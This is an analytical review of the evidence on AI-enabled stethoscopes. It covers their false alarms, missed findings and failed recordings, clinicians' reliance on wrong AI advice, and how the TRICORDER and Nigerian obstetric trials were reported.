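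The main objection is that evidence gathered after clearance may come too late or not at all. The FDA cleared EMAS in 2022, but the outside evaluation appeared only in 2025, the year Eko applied to sell EMAS's successor. A company with a product on sale also has little to gain from a trial that might go badly. Each cleared product can also serve as the predicate for the next. The predicate for Tyto's 2026 wheeze detector was the 2023 version, whose predicate was the rule-based tool. Tyto had compared that tool with doctors listening to recordings. None of these comparisons measured patient outcomes.

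Fast clearance is easiest to defend when a clinician reviews every result. The case for it is weakest for negative results at home, which a parent may take as a reason not to seek advice. Tyto's label tells families to consult a professional, but the company's 2023 and 2026 summaries include no study of what families do after a negative result. Tyto also reused the usability testing from its older product, even though that product detects more wheezes than the new one does.

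## What false alarms, missed findings and failed recordings lead to

A percentage doesn't show how many people an error affects, so a clinic considering one of these tools should first convert the tool's accuracy figures into numbers of patients.

### Errors per 1,000 patients

The table applies the sensitivity (77.5%) and specificity (78.3%) that Guo and colleagues measured for Eko's tool for detecting reduced ejection fraction to 1,000 people who all get a result. The first column of figures uses their study's prevalence of 7.1%. The last assumes 2%, which a practice might find if it tested people at lower risk.

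| | Prevalence 7.1% | Prevalence 2% |
|---|---|---|
| People with a low ejection fraction | 71 | 20 |
| Found | 55 | 15 or 16 |
| Missed | 16 | 4 or 5 |
| False alarms | 202 | 213 |
| Positive predictive value | 21% | 7% |
| Negative predictive value | 98% | 99% |

At the lower prevalence, far fewer people have the condition, but the number of false alarms hardly changes. Doctors would therefore investigate about 14 people without the condition for each case they found, compared with about four at a prevalence of 7.1%.

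At a prevalence of 7.1%, a tool that flagged people at random would have a negative predictive value of 93%, not far below the real tool's 98%. At a prevalence of 2%, the random tool would also reach 98%. A more useful measure is how far a normal result lowers the chance of disease. For the average patient in the study, the chance falls from 7.1% to about 2%, but for a breathless patient whose doctor puts it at 30%, it falls only to 11%.

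The developers chose the threshold that gave the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. This gives a percentage point of sensitivity the same weight as a point of specificity, although far more people are without the condition than with it. At a prevalence of 7.1%, it means accepting up to 13 extra false alarms to find one more case, and at 2%, up to 49. A clinic may find either trade-off acceptable, but the developers chose the threshold without knowing how common the condition is there.

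The false alarm rate also varies with patients' age and heart rhythm. Specificity was 87% in people aged 31 to 50, 71% in those over 70, and 50% in people with permanent atrial fibrillation. A clinic for older people can expect more false alarms than the table shows. Some of them may still be useful warnings. Guo and colleagues cite follow-up studies in which people with a false alarm were about four times as likely to later develop a low ejection fraction as people the software correctly cleared.

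### A wheeze detector in a parent's hands

Tyto's home wheeze detector misses the wheeze in 45 of every 100 recordings that contain one, according to its FDA file. A negative result should therefore reassure a parent less when the child was already likely to be wheezing. The table assumes 1,000 recordings and the published specificity of 99%.

| Recordings with a wheeze | Found | Missed | False alarms | Chance of a wheeze after a negative result |
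|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 27 | 23 | 10 | 2% |
| 30% | 165 | 135 | 7 | 16% |
| 50% | 275 | 225 | 5 | 31% |

Parents are most likely to use the device when a child is coughing or short of breath, which is when a negative result is least reliable. Recording again may not help much, because the software will probably miss a faint wheeze both times. Two attempts would reduce the misses to 20 of 100 wheezes (0.45²) only if the misses were independent.

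A correct negative result can also mislead. The software detects only wheezes, so a child with pneumonia who has crackles but no wheeze should get a negative result. In a very severe asthma attack, wheezing may fade because so little air is moving. Tyto's system sends the result to both the family and the clinician, so a parent may see it before a professional has interpreted it.

### When the tool gives no answer

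Accuracy studies often leave out patients whose recordings failed. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends a stricter rule, called "intention to diagnose", which counts a failed test as a miss if the patient has the disease and as a false alarm if the patient does not.

Applying the rule to the results in *External evaluation of a commercial artificial intelligence-augmented digital auscultation platform* lowers the sensitivity of Eko's murmur software from 39% to 31% and its specificity from 82% to 65%. The lower figures are correct only if the software rejected the same share of recordings, 21%, from patients with and without valve disease. If it had rejected 30% of the recordings from patients with valve disease, sensitivity would be 28%.

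The ejection fraction study needs no such assumption, and the rule lowers its sensitivity to 66% and its specificity to 71%. Of 1,000 patients like those in the study, about 93 would get no result, including 11 with a low ejection fraction.

The lower specificity applies to a clinic that refers everyone whose recording fails. If staff treat failed recordings as normal results, those failures cause no unnecessary scans, but the 11 people with a weak heart go undetected. Repeating the recording is the obvious solution, and moving the stethoscope may help. In *Point-of-care screening for heart failure with reduced ejection fraction using artificial intelligence*, Bachtiger, Petri and colleagues (2022) allowed one attempt at each position on the chest. The ECG was inadequate in 7% of patients at the pulmonary position and 19% at the aortic position.

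Recordings fail more often in some patients than in others, and many of the failures come from restless small children. In the smartphone study by Pais-Cunha and colleagues, the model found 63% of the wheezes in preschool children's usable recordings, but a third of their recordings were unusable. If wheezes were equally common in the unusable recordings, the model would have found 42% of all wheezes in that age group. Failure rates can be much lower. Park and colleagues used software to remove background noise, and their listeners could not interpret the recordings of 6.4% of children with pneumonia and 5.6% of children without it.

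Larger bodies weaken the signal. *A clinical study to evaluate the safe and effective use* of a disposable stethoscope cover provides some evidence of this. Users of the cover rated sound quality an average of 4.3 in people of normal weight and 3.8 in those with the most severe obesity. *Early Detection of Acute Chest Syndrome Through Electronic Recording and Analysis*, a study of how sound travels through the chest, dropped 12 people with a body mass index over 30 because the signal was too weak, including three of the 11 patients who had acute chest syndrome.

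ECG-based tools can fail to give a result because of the patient's heart condition. Eko's tool gave a result for 91% of all patients but only about 85% of those with permanent atrial fibrillation or a pacemaker. A noisy clinic probably also causes more failures. Melbye, Rudebeck and Pasterkamp (2026), in *Chest auscultation*, point out that people are good at picking out one sound among many and ask whether software can learn to do it as well. They give no failure rates for quiet and noisy rooms.

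### After a false heart alarm

In British general practice, a patient flagged for heart failure has a heart scan and a blood test for BNP, a hormone that rises in heart failure. In TRICORDER, a British trial, two thirds of the people flagged for heart failure did not have it, according to the British Heart Foundation's *AI stethoscope can detect three heart conditions in 15 seconds*.

A blood test can spare some people a scan, but perhaps fewer than a clinic would hope, because atrial fibrillation also raises the hormone the test measures. Atrial fibrillation was present in 20% of the people whom Eko's tool wrongly flagged, compared with 6% of those it correctly cleared. If all 257 flagged people in the first column of the table needed a scan, and the local service had 20 spare appointments a week, they would fill the spare appointments for nearly 13 weeks, and other patients might wait longer.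 This estimate is for a hypothetical clinic, because Guo and colleagues did not measure waiting times.

The best evidence on scans is more reassuring. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* describes a randomised trial of software that screens ordinary ECGs for a low ejection fraction, with 120 primary care teams and 22,641 patients. Teams with the software diagnosed the condition in 2.1% of patients, compared with 1.6% under usual care, and the number of scans did not differ significantly between the groups. Doctors may have chosen patients for scans more accurately, or they may have ignored many alarms. An AI stethoscope that doctors use on most of their patients could still produce more alarms than software that analyses only the ECGs they order.

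Murmurs in children already lead to many unnecessary scans. *Innocent Heart Murmur* reports that scans and repeat visits are common, even though US guidance calls a first scan for a presumed innocent murmur "rarely appropriate". Melbye and colleagues cite one centre where the share of innocent murmurs rose from 60% to 84% between 2007 and 2013.

*Parental anxiety levels before and after pediatric cardiology evaluation with echocardiography* (Kıztanır and Elmalı, 2026) surveyed 241 parents in Turkey whose children were under two and had been referred with a murmur but no symptoms. Families typically waited one to two weeks for the appointment. On a scale from 20 to 80, where 40 or more indicates significant anxiety, the parents averaged 51.2 just before the examination and 45.9 shortly after a doctor had explained the result. Parents whose child had a completely normal scan still averaged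 48.0. Only 13% of the children needed follow-up.

Kıztanır and Elmalı had no comparison group and no scores from before the referral, so they can't show how much of the anxiety the murmur caused. They also took their last measurement within minutes of the explanation. Other research suggests that the effects can last. *Parental anxiety related to referral of childhood heart murmur* cites an older study of healthy children whose parents had once believed the child had a heart problem. Of these children, 40% were restricted in some way. In *Psychological Effects of False-Positive Results in Expanded Newborn Screening in China*, 39% of mothers worried about their child's future development after a false alarm, compared with 10% of mothers whose babies had normal results. None of these studies involved a stethoscope with AI. A false alarm may cause less worry if a doctor can dismiss it during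 the same visit.

### After a false lung finding

With lung sounds, the main concern is that errors will lead to unnecessary antibiotics. *The Effect of Amoxicillin in Adult Patients Presenting to Primary Care* reports that European GPs prescribe antibiotics to more than half of patients with an acute cough. Trial data show a benefit only for patients with pneumonia on an X-ray or a confirmed infection with both viruses and bacteria.

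Doctors prescribe antibiotics more often when they hear crackles. Gillespie, Butler and colleagues (2021), in *Associations with antibiotic prescribing for acute exacerbation of COPD in primary care*, analysed trial data on 649 people in England and Wales with a flare-up of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The odds of a prescription were 5.2 times as high if the clinician had recorded crackles and 1.6 times as high for a wheeze. For a patient who would otherwise have a 25% chance of getting antibiotics, an odds ratio of 5.2 raises the chance to about 63%. The link with crackles was strong even when a blood test showed little inflammation, a result for which the trial's guidance advised against antibiotics.

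*Effect of a multi-faceted quality improvement intervention on inappropriate antibiotic use* found a similar pattern in Kenyan children admitted to hospital with diarrhoea. Those with recorded crackles were more likely to get inappropriate antibiotics, even though the clinicians had not diagnosed pneumonia.

Neither study proves that crackles caused the prescriptions. A doctor who already intends to prescribe may be more likely to hear crackles, and patients with crackles may be sicker. The idea that a false crackle report from software would have the same effect is a further inference. A false wheeze report could also lead to an unnecessary inhaler prescription, but neither study counted these.

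Accurate reports of crackles could do more harm than false ones. Melbye and colleagues cite a study of adults with a cough in which doctors heard crackles in 59% of the 140 patients with pneumonia on an X-ray and in 7% of the 2,670 without it. A perfect crackle detector would therefore flag about 83 patients with pneumonia and 187 without, so roughly seven in ten of the patients it flagged would have no pneumonia visible on an X-ray.

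### After false reassurance

The harm from a missed case depends on what would have happened without the tool. Everyone in the ejection fraction study was already due to have a scan. For every 1,000 patients, cancelling the scans of everyone the tool cleared would have avoided 743 scans and missed 16 people with a weak heart. If doctors use the tool on people who would not otherwise have had a scan, those it misses are no worse off at first. They can be harmed later if a normal result makes them or their doctor slower to act when symptoms appear or get worse.

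Late diagnosis of heart failure is common even without AI. According to a plan from England's health service that Bachtiger and colleagues cite, 80% of diagnoses happen in hospital, although 40% of patients had symptoms that should have prompted an earlier assessment. False reassurance could add to these delays, but that is an inference, because accuracy studies compare a tool's result with a scan and don't follow what patients and doctors do next.

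### Whether a clinician's review catches the errors

The usual reply to these concerns is that a clinician makes the final decision. For example, the FDA asks healthcare providers to consider the result from Tyto's detector together with the recording and other patient data.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested how well such a review works for heart sounds. They asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students to classify 40 recordings as normal or abnormal, and told them the advice they would see came from a system with 96% accuracy. The researchers had in fact set the advice themselves, so that it was right for 90% of the first ten recordings, then for 60%, 50% and finally none.

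The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, where all the advice was wrong. Because there were only two possible answers, participants agreed with the wrong advice 42% of the time in that block. Some of those errors would have happened without the advice. But half of the participants also classified each recording before they saw the advice, and from the second block onwards those unaided answers were more accurate than the answers participants gave with advice.

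Judging before seeing the advice did not protect participants as the software became less reliable. In the last block, those who judged first scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first, a gap that could be due to chance. The judge-first group also lost confidence in its unaided answers during the session, although the accuracy of those answers did not fall. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants may have doubted themselves more than the software. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned the declining reliability unprompted, and 18 did so when asked directly about changes.

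The experiment was harsher than normal practice. Real software rarely goes from 90% to 0% within 40 recordings, and the participants had no patient to examine. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, which may have confused people. That mismatch can't explain the harm from wrong advice in the second and third blocks, where the pictures matched.

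Wrong AI suggestions have also misled clinicians in experiments on other diagnostic tasks. *Augmentation or erosion* describes one in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

Warning people that an AI can be wrong doesn't seem to stop them from following incorrect advice. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians reading chest X-rays did so even after researchers had told them the system was unreliable. In an experiment with simulated tissue samples, described in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants who used the AI without a warning misclassified 35% of the samples on which it was wrong. Those who had been warned misclassified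 32%, and those who worked without AI misclassified 4%. The warning may have had a more lasting benefit, because in a second phase the error rates on such samples were 24% without a warning and 15% with one.

Good advice also helps clinicians, so the overall effect can be positive. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of X-ray interpretation, accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. At those rates, the gains outweigh the losses if the AI is right more than about a quarter of the time. But in the heart sound experiment, advice that was right 60% of the time made people perform worse. The break-even point evidently varies a lot between tasks, so a clinic can't assume that a tool that helped radiographers will help its GPs.

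Some digital stethoscopes now report atrial fibrillation, as ECG software does. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of ECGs from patient care in which software had wrongly reported atrial fibrillation. Clinicians accepted the error in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm and blood clotting.

Clinicians can correct only the errors they can check. They can replay a recording to listen for a murmur or wheeze, but they can't hear a low ejection fraction or reliably see one in a 15-second ECG. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't readily identify which signal features lead to their tool's results. Only another test can expose a mistake by this kind of tool. Melbye and colleagues also fear that clinicians who leave the listening to software will lose the skill they need to check it, although they base this mostly on experience in other fields of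 medicine.

Missed findings are the hardest to catch, because a doctor who reviews only the flagged recordings never hears them. If 5% of recordings contain a wheeze and a doctor can hear 80% of the wheezes Tyto's software misses, the doctor would have to replay about 963 unflagged recordings out of every 1,000 to find 18 more wheezes. That would use up most of the time the software was supposed to save.

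## Trials in routine care

Two randomised trials, one in British general practice and one in Nigerian maternity care, have tested whether having Eko's AI stethoscope changes care. Both concerned the heart, so they provide no direct evidence about wheeze or crackle detectors.

### The main result of TRICORDER

Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026), in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, randomly assigned 205 UK practices, rather than individual patients, to receive the stethoscope or continue usual care. The 96 practices that received it had 701,933 registered patients, and the 109 that continued usual care had 851,242. Over 12 months, 972 clinicians used the stethoscope in 12,725 examinations.

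According to *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, the trial's protocol (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2025), the team put an Eko DUO in each practice's consulting rooms, installed its app on the clinicians' own phones and held one training session in person. Three algorithms analysed a 15-second recording of sound and ECG and gave yes-or-no results for a low ejection fraction, atrial fibrillation and valve disease. Clinicians decided whom to examine, and a regional guideline set out the next steps after a positive result.

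The main outcome was the number of new heart failure diagnoses in patients' health records. In the intention-to-treat analysis, which compares all registered patients according to their practice's assignment, the rate in the stethoscope practices was 0.94 times the rate in the others (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). The researchers also found no difference in whether people were diagnosed in the community or after an emergency admission, although they had hoped for more diagnoses in the community. Hinze reports in *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined* that diagnoses of atrial fibrillation and valve disease did not increase significantly.

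The raw counts look worse for the stethoscope than the published ratio does. Medcalf, in *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, reports 1,342 new cases of heart failure in the stethoscope practices and 1,984 in the others. That is 1.9 and 2.3 per 1,000 registered patients, a ratio of 0.82. The protocol planned a statistical model that adjusts for differences between practices, which may explain why the published ratio is closer to 1. The stethoscope probably didn't cause the shortfall, because clinicians used it on so few patients. More likely, the two groups of practices already differed in how often they diagnosed or recorded heart failure.

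The trial's outcome is also broader than the algorithm's target, an ejection fraction of 40% or less. The researchers counted every type of heart failure, including cases in which the ejection fraction is normal, because British practices record the subtypes inconsistently.

### Examined patients and their matched controls

The trial also produced much more favourable figures in what the researchers call a per-protocol analysis, which compares patients who were examined with the stethoscope at least once to similar patients from the control practices.

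| New diagnoses | All registered patients, as randomised | Examined patients against matched controls |
|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 0.94 (0.86 to 1.02) | 2.33 (1.28 to 4.26) |
| Atrial fibrillation | No significant difference | 3.45 (2.24 to 5.32) |
| Valve disease | No significant difference | 1.92 (1.09 to 3.40) |

The biostatistician Thomas Lumley explains in StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026) that the controls had seen a clinician face to face at least once, but nobody had necessarily listened to their hearts. The analysis leaves out about half of the examined patients because the researchers could not link them to the records they needed.

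The researchers used propensity scores to find controls. A propensity score estimates how likely a patient was to have the examination, based on the patient's recorded characteristics. The researchers paired each examined patient with a control who had a similar score. This can balance age, blood pressure and known illnesses between the groups, but not factors missing from the records, such as a doctor's suspicion that a patient's heart is failing.

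That suspicion matters because it is a reason to pick up the stethoscope. An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the tool does nothing. Among patients of the same age and medical history, 6% of those who come in breathless get a heart failure diagnosis within a year, compared with 1% of those who come about something else. If 60% of the examined patients were breathless but only 15% of their matched controls were, the rates would be:

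- examined patients: 0.60 × 6% + 0.40 × 1% = 4.0%
- matched controls: 0.15 × 6% + 0.85 × 1% = 1.75%

A tool with no effect would still produce a ratio of 2.3 here, almost exactly what the trial found for heart failure. Matching would remove this bias only if the records showed which patients were breathless and the researchers matched on that.

Randomisation made the two groups of practices comparable, but clinicians still chose which patients to examine within a practice, so it can't prevent bias in a comparison based on who was examined. In a comment on Lumley's article, Florian Klinglmueller points out that, according to the Lancet paper, the examined patients were older and more likely to have high blood pressure and kidney disease. Matching may have corrected for those differences, but they show that clinicians did not choose patients at random.

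The researchers took the two results as a sign that the tool works but practices used it too little. Patrik Bächtiger, one of the trial's leaders, told Medcalf that the algorithms "performed well" and that the benefit depended on whether clinicians could use them easily in busy clinics. Lumley accepts that the per-protocol difference could reflect a real benefit, but objects that the comparison is no longer randomised, so the evidence depends on how similar the researchers could make the two groups.

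### What a doubling would do to the practice total

The researchers' explanation can be checked with some arithmetic. The 12,725 examinations equal 1.8% of the patients registered with the stethoscope practices. Even a large benefit for so few people might disappear in the total. How far it would disappear depends on how likely those people were to get a heart failure diagnosis anyway:

practice ratio = 1 + f × m × (k − 1)

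Here f is the share of registered patients examined (0.018), m is the examined patients' risk of a new diagnosis compared with the average registered patient's, and k is the factor by which the tool multiplies their diagnoses. If the examined patients had average risk and the tool doubled their diagnoses, the practice ratio would be 1 + 0.018 × 1 × 1 = 1.018. A trial of this size could not detect an increase of 1.8%.

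But the examined patients probably had a higher risk than average. Registered patients were about 44 years old on average, and most had no reason to see a doctor about their heart, whereas the British Heart Foundation describes the examined patients as people with breathlessness, fatigue or swollen legs. The table varies the examined patients' risk and assumes two new diagnoses a year per 1,000 registered patients, about the rate in the trial, and one examination per person.

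| Risk of examined patients, compared with average | Diagnoses expected among them without the tool | Practice ratio if the tool doubles their diagnoses | Largest effect on them that fits the trial's upper limit of 1.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 25 | 1.02 | 2.1 times |
| 3 times | 76 | 1.05 | 1.4 times |
| 5 times | 127 | 1.09 | 1.2 times |
| 10 times | 255 | 1.18 | 1.1 times |

If the examined patients had five times the average risk, a true doubling among them would have raised the practice total by 9%, well outside the trial's confidence interval. Low use therefore can't fully explain the difference between the two results unless the examined patients were close to average risk. If they had three times the average risk, a smaller increase among them, of 28% to 37%, would fit both the randomised result and the lower end of the per-protocol interval.

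Several things could weaken this argument. Some people may have had more than one examination, some already had heart failure and could not get a new diagnosis, and examinations late in the year left little time for a diagnosis to reach the records. Even if these factors halved the number of diagnoses the tool could affect, doubling diagnoses among people at five times the average risk would still raise the total by about 4.5%. The gap between the raw ratio of 0.82 and the published 0.94 is a larger reason for doubt. It suggests that the practices differed considerably for reasons unrelated to the tool, so the result may depend on how the model handled those differences.

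The null result is good evidence that giving practices this stethoscope and a training session won't raise heart failure diagnoses by more than about 2% within a year. It also makes it unlikely that diagnoses doubled among the patients examined with it, if those patients were at much higher risk than average. It doesn't rule out a modest benefit for them, and it can't show what would happen if doctors used the tool on every breathless patient.

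The protocol suggests that dilution was a problem from the start. The investigators expected at least 60 stethoscope examinations a year in a typical practice of 8,500 patients, or 0.7% of them. The trial was large enough to detect an increase from about 17 to 22 heart failure diagnoses per practice. With 60 examinations, that would have required an extra diagnosis for every 12 people examined. The practices averaged 133 examinations, more than twice the expected minimum, so "too little use" is accurate relative to the number of registered patients but not relative to the trial's plan.

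### Why use fell

Practices averaged 133 examinations each, but use was very uneven. Citing the Lancet paper, Pillay reports in *The Algorithm Is Not Enough!* that five practices made 34% of all recordings and that one of them made nearly a fifth. If examinations followed the same pattern, the other 91 practices averaged fewer than eight a month. Across all practices, clinicians averaged 13 examinations each in the year.

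Use also fell over time. Nearly 40% of practices had stopped using the stethoscope by the twelfth month, according to Pillay, and the British Heart Foundation reports that 70% had stopped or used it infrequently. The protocol listed possible remedies for when average use fell below five recordings a month per practice, such as more training and a connection to the health record system. But a few enthusiastic practices could keep the average above five while most others lost interest.

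Clinicians mostly blamed how the device fitted into their work. It was not connected to the practice's electronic records, so they had to type in the results themselves. Some also found it frustrating to get a clean signal. When the researchers asked what would help most, clinicians ranked a connection to the records above payment for using the device. Opening an app, pairing a phone and copying out the result can make a 15-second recording take much longer.

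Pillay contrasts this with EAGLE, an American primary care trial in which ECG software did increase diagnoses of a low ejection fraction. The software ran on ECGs that doctors had already ordered, and when the result was positive, an alert in the patient's record recommended a heart scan. Doctors did not need another device, and use was almost complete. The 2026 review *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* adds that the effect was larger among patients whom the software flagged as high risk, whose odds of diagnosis were 1.43 times as high (1.08 to 1.91), as would be expected if the alerts caused the extra diagnoses.

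EAGLE also had a statistical advantage. It counted diagnoses among people who were given an ECG, while TRICORDER counted them among everyone on the practices' lists, so the software could affect nearly everyone in EAGLE's comparison. The difference between the two results is therefore weaker evidence that workflow matters than it first appears. Pillay concludes that the gap between the technology's potential and its results is "almost entirely an implementation problem", but that follows only if the per-protocol figures measure a real effect of the tool.

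### Alarms and missed cases

Two thirds of the stethoscope's heart failure alarms in TRICORDER were false, compared with four in five in Guo and colleagues' study. The share may have been lower in TRICORDER because GPs chose patients with symptoms. The TRICORDER researchers advise against using the stethoscope for routine checks on healthy people, because a larger share of the alarms would be false.

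Klinglmueller reports that the Lancet paper on the trial gives sensitivities between 20% and 40% and specificities above 90%, and says he could not find how the researchers established who really had disease. Imperial College London's *Artificial Intelligence tool could help GPs diagnose heart failure* reports that an earlier London study of the same stethoscope found a higher sensitivity, 91%, and a lower specificity, 80%.

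The reference standard could account for part of the drop. If the researchers used diagnoses in health records, they would have counted heart failure with a normal ejection fraction as a miss, although the algorithm is not designed to detect it. Health records can also overstate a tool's accuracy, because a patient with a negative result is less likely to have a scan, and a missed case may never enter the records.

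The low sensitivity is also hard to reconcile with the per-protocol results. If the tool multiplied heart failure diagnoses by 2.33, then 57% (1.33 / 2.33) of the diagnoses among examined patients would not have happened without it. The corresponding shares are 71% for atrial fibrillation and 48% for valve disease. But if the researchers measured sensitivity against recorded diagnoses, at most 40% of the examined patients with a diagnosis had a positive result. In that case, positive results could not explain the whole increase for any of the three conditions.

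The rest might come from doctors who already suspected heart disease and ordered tests regardless of the stethoscope's result. The examination may also have prompted some doctors to think about the heart. For heart failure and valve disease, chance could also explain the rest, because their confidence intervals include much smaller increases. For atrial fibrillation, even the lower confidence limit of 2.24 implies that 55% of diagnoses were extra.

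Klinglmueller also objects to using the number of diagnoses as a main outcome, because a doctor who diagnosed heart failure by rolling a die would score well on it. British patients normally have a blood test and a scan before a diagnosis, which limits this problem. Still, the number of diagnoses doesn't measure how many were correct or whether patients did better. Lumley agreed that the trial's main outcome should probably have been a measure of diagnostic accuracy.

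### From the conference to the journal

Most people first heard of TRICORDER through news reports that used the per-protocol figures and left out the trial's main result. Bächtiger had presented the trial in a late-breaking trials session at the European Society of Cardiology congress, held from 29 August to 1 September 2025 (European Society of Cardiology, 2025). The BBC and the Guardian covered the trial as a success, and the British Heart Foundation, which helped fund it, announced that patients examined with the stethoscope were twice as likely to receive a heart failure diagnosis.

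Diagnostics World's *AI-Stethoscope Increases Cardiac Condition Diagnoses in Routine Care* (2025) reported that "one of the largest randomized evaluations of AI in routine care" had shown a significant increase in diagnoses, then listed the three per-protocol ratios. A reader would naturally assume that these ratios came from the randomised comparison. Eko Health called the trial a "historic leap" in the headline of its announcement.

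The Lancet paper, published in January 2026, put the randomised comparison first. Lumley notes that the trial had already finished by the time of the congress, so the congress and the paper differed in which analysis people heard about. He credits the researchers and the journal for the order of results in the paper, but criticises the journal for announcing that AI stethoscopes "show promise".

The earlier impression persisted in some coverage after the trial was published. Eko Health's *The Lancet Publishes TRICORDER Study* (2026) again leads with increases of 2.3, 3.5 and 1.9 times and does not mention that heart failure diagnoses did not differ between the randomised groups. It also quotes Nicholas Peters, the trial's senior author, as saying the findings affirm that AI can "improve population-level outcomes", although the trial found no such improvement. Digital Health's *AI stethoscope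 study published in The Lancet* (2026) reports the null result but opens by saying that the stethoscope could help detect heart conditions "faster and more frequently".

The British Heart Foundation's 2025 article was more balanced than most in reporting both the false alarms and the fall in use. But none of the 2025 reports mentioned that practices with the stethoscope diagnosed no more heart failure than practices without it.

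### Screening pregnant and postpartum women in Nigeria

The Nigerian trial had a positive main result. In *Artificial intelligence guided screening for cardiomyopathies in an obstetric population*, Adedinsewo, Morales-Lara and colleagues (2024) studied women who were pregnant or had given birth within the past year. Some women develop a weak heart around this time, a condition called peripartum cardiomyopathy. Nigeria has the highest reported rate in the world, about one case in 96 deliveries. Doctors can easily miss the condition because its symptoms, such as breathlessness and swollen legs, are also common in healthy pregnancies.

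The researchers randomly assigned 1,232 women at six teaching hospitals to screening or usual care, and 1,195 completed the first visit. Women in the screened group had two chest recordings and a handheld ECG taken with an Eko DUO, and a positive result on any of the three counted as a positive screen. They also had a standard 12-lead ECG, which a second AI tool analysed, and an echocardiogram. The control group had a 12-lead ECG too, but during the trial the software estimated only age and sex from it. They had an echocardiogram only if their doctor ordered one.

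For the main outcome, patients in the control group counted as cases if a scan showed an ejection fraction below 50%. Patients in the screened group also needed a positive AI result.

| | Screened (587 women) | Usual care (608 women) | Odds or hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak heart found, AI stethoscope | 24 | 12 | 2.12 (1.05 to 4.27) |
| Weak heart found, cleared 12-lead ECG tool | 20 | 12 | 1.75 (0.85 to 3.62) |
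| Weak heart found, original 12-lead ECG tool | 18 | 12 | 1.57 (0.75 to 3.29) |
| Any complication on the trial's list | 100 | 104 | 1.00 (0.74 to 1.35) |
| Deaths from heart or circulatory disease | 5 | 3 | 1.75 (0.42 to 7.33) |
| All deaths | 12 | 3 | 4.20 (1.18 to 14.87) |

Hospitals would have to screen about 47 women with the stethoscope to find one extra case. However, the statistical evidence is weak. One more diagnosis in the control group would have raised the p-value from 0.032 to 0.052, above the usual limit of 0.05. The researchers also compared three AI tools with the same 12 control cases without correcting for multiple comparisons, and only the stethoscope produced a significant difference.

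A more basic problem is that the hospitals looked for disease much harder in one group than in the other. Every woman in the screened group had a scan, so a correct positive AI result was almost certain to lead to a diagnosis. In the control group, a woman had a scan only if a doctor suspected heart disease, and she might have had to pay for it or come back another day. Women with a positive AI result would also face those obstacles in ordinary care, so part of the increase may come from the guaranteed scans.

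Weak hearts were probably at least as common in the control group. After the trial, the researchers also ran the 12-lead tool on the controls' ECGs, and it flagged 7.3% of the controls, compared with 5.2% of the screened women. This suggests that usual care missed cases. But scanning every woman would have found at least as many, so the trial doesn't show that finding them required AI.

The stethoscope could reduce the number of scans needed. At the first visit it flagged 122 of the 580 women with usable recordings, including 22 of the 23 with a weak heart. A hospital that scanned only the flagged women would have needed about a fifth as many scans and missed one case. Recording from a single position, with the stethoscope held at an angle across the upper left chest, would have flagged 65 women, including 20 of the 23. Fewer scans could matter a great deal in a country with about 450 cardiologists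 for more than 200 million people. But these accuracy results come from the screened group alone, and the comparison with the control group provides no further evidence for them.

The trial was a limited test of repeated screening. Only 61% of the women returned for a second visit, and 33 of the 36 cases in the two groups came from the first. The researchers also did not exclude women with a known heart problem, so some participants may have had one before the trial.

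Eko Health extracted the recordings and AI results and sent them to the researchers, but had no part in the design or analysis. The Mayo Clinic paid for most of the trial and could profit from the algorithms, which several of the researchers co-invented.

Twelve women died in the screened group and three in the other group. Most of the 12 deaths were from kidney failure, infection or unknown causes, and a brief recording and an ultrasound scan are unlikely to have caused them. Adedinsewo and colleagues suggest that the hospitals heard about more deaths in the screened group because they saw those women more often. Nigeria has no national death registry, and the researchers learned of nine of the 15 deaths by phone. With so few deaths, chance could also have produced much of the difference. The trial had no independent safety board to examine the deaths as they occurred, because the researchers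 considered the risk to participants minimal.

Complications were equally common in the trial's two groups, although peripartum cardiomyopathy is treatable and earlier diagnosis ought to help. The trial left treatment to each woman's own doctor. Showing that screening prevents deaths or complications would take a larger trial that also follows what doctors do after a positive result.

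## The evidence to require before and after deployment

No single study covers everything that can go wrong between a recording and a patient's care. A hospital, clinic or regulator therefore needs a sequence of tests, each aimed at a different failure. The pass criteria in the table are examples, and buyers should set their own before seeing any results.

| Test | Design | Example of a pass criterion | Failure it guards against |
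|---|---|---|---|
| Written intended use | One page on the patients, user, device, finding and next step | Every possible result, including "no result", has a next step | Staff use a murmur detector to rule out valve disease |
| Locked model and threshold | Developer records both before the accuracy study | The version on sale is the version in the study | A threshold that suits only the test data |
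| Accuracy study | Consecutive patients, all with the reference test; clinicians examine the same patients | Lower confidence limits for sensitivity and specificity are above agreed minimums | Results that depend on easy cases |
| Device study | Same patients on old and new devices in random order | Confidence interval rules out a loss of more than 5 points | A model that works on only one stethoscope |
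| Silent run | Staff use the tool on site with its results hidden | Failed recordings and alarms stay within agreed limits | Local patients, staff or rooms that differ from the study's |
| Randomised trial, if the seller claims a benefit | Random assignment, with every patient counted | Confidence interval excludes "no benefit" | An accurate tool that changes nothing |
| Monitoring | Monthly counts and a yearly check of negative results | Counts stay within limits, and a named person can switch the tool off | Decline after an update or a change in patients |

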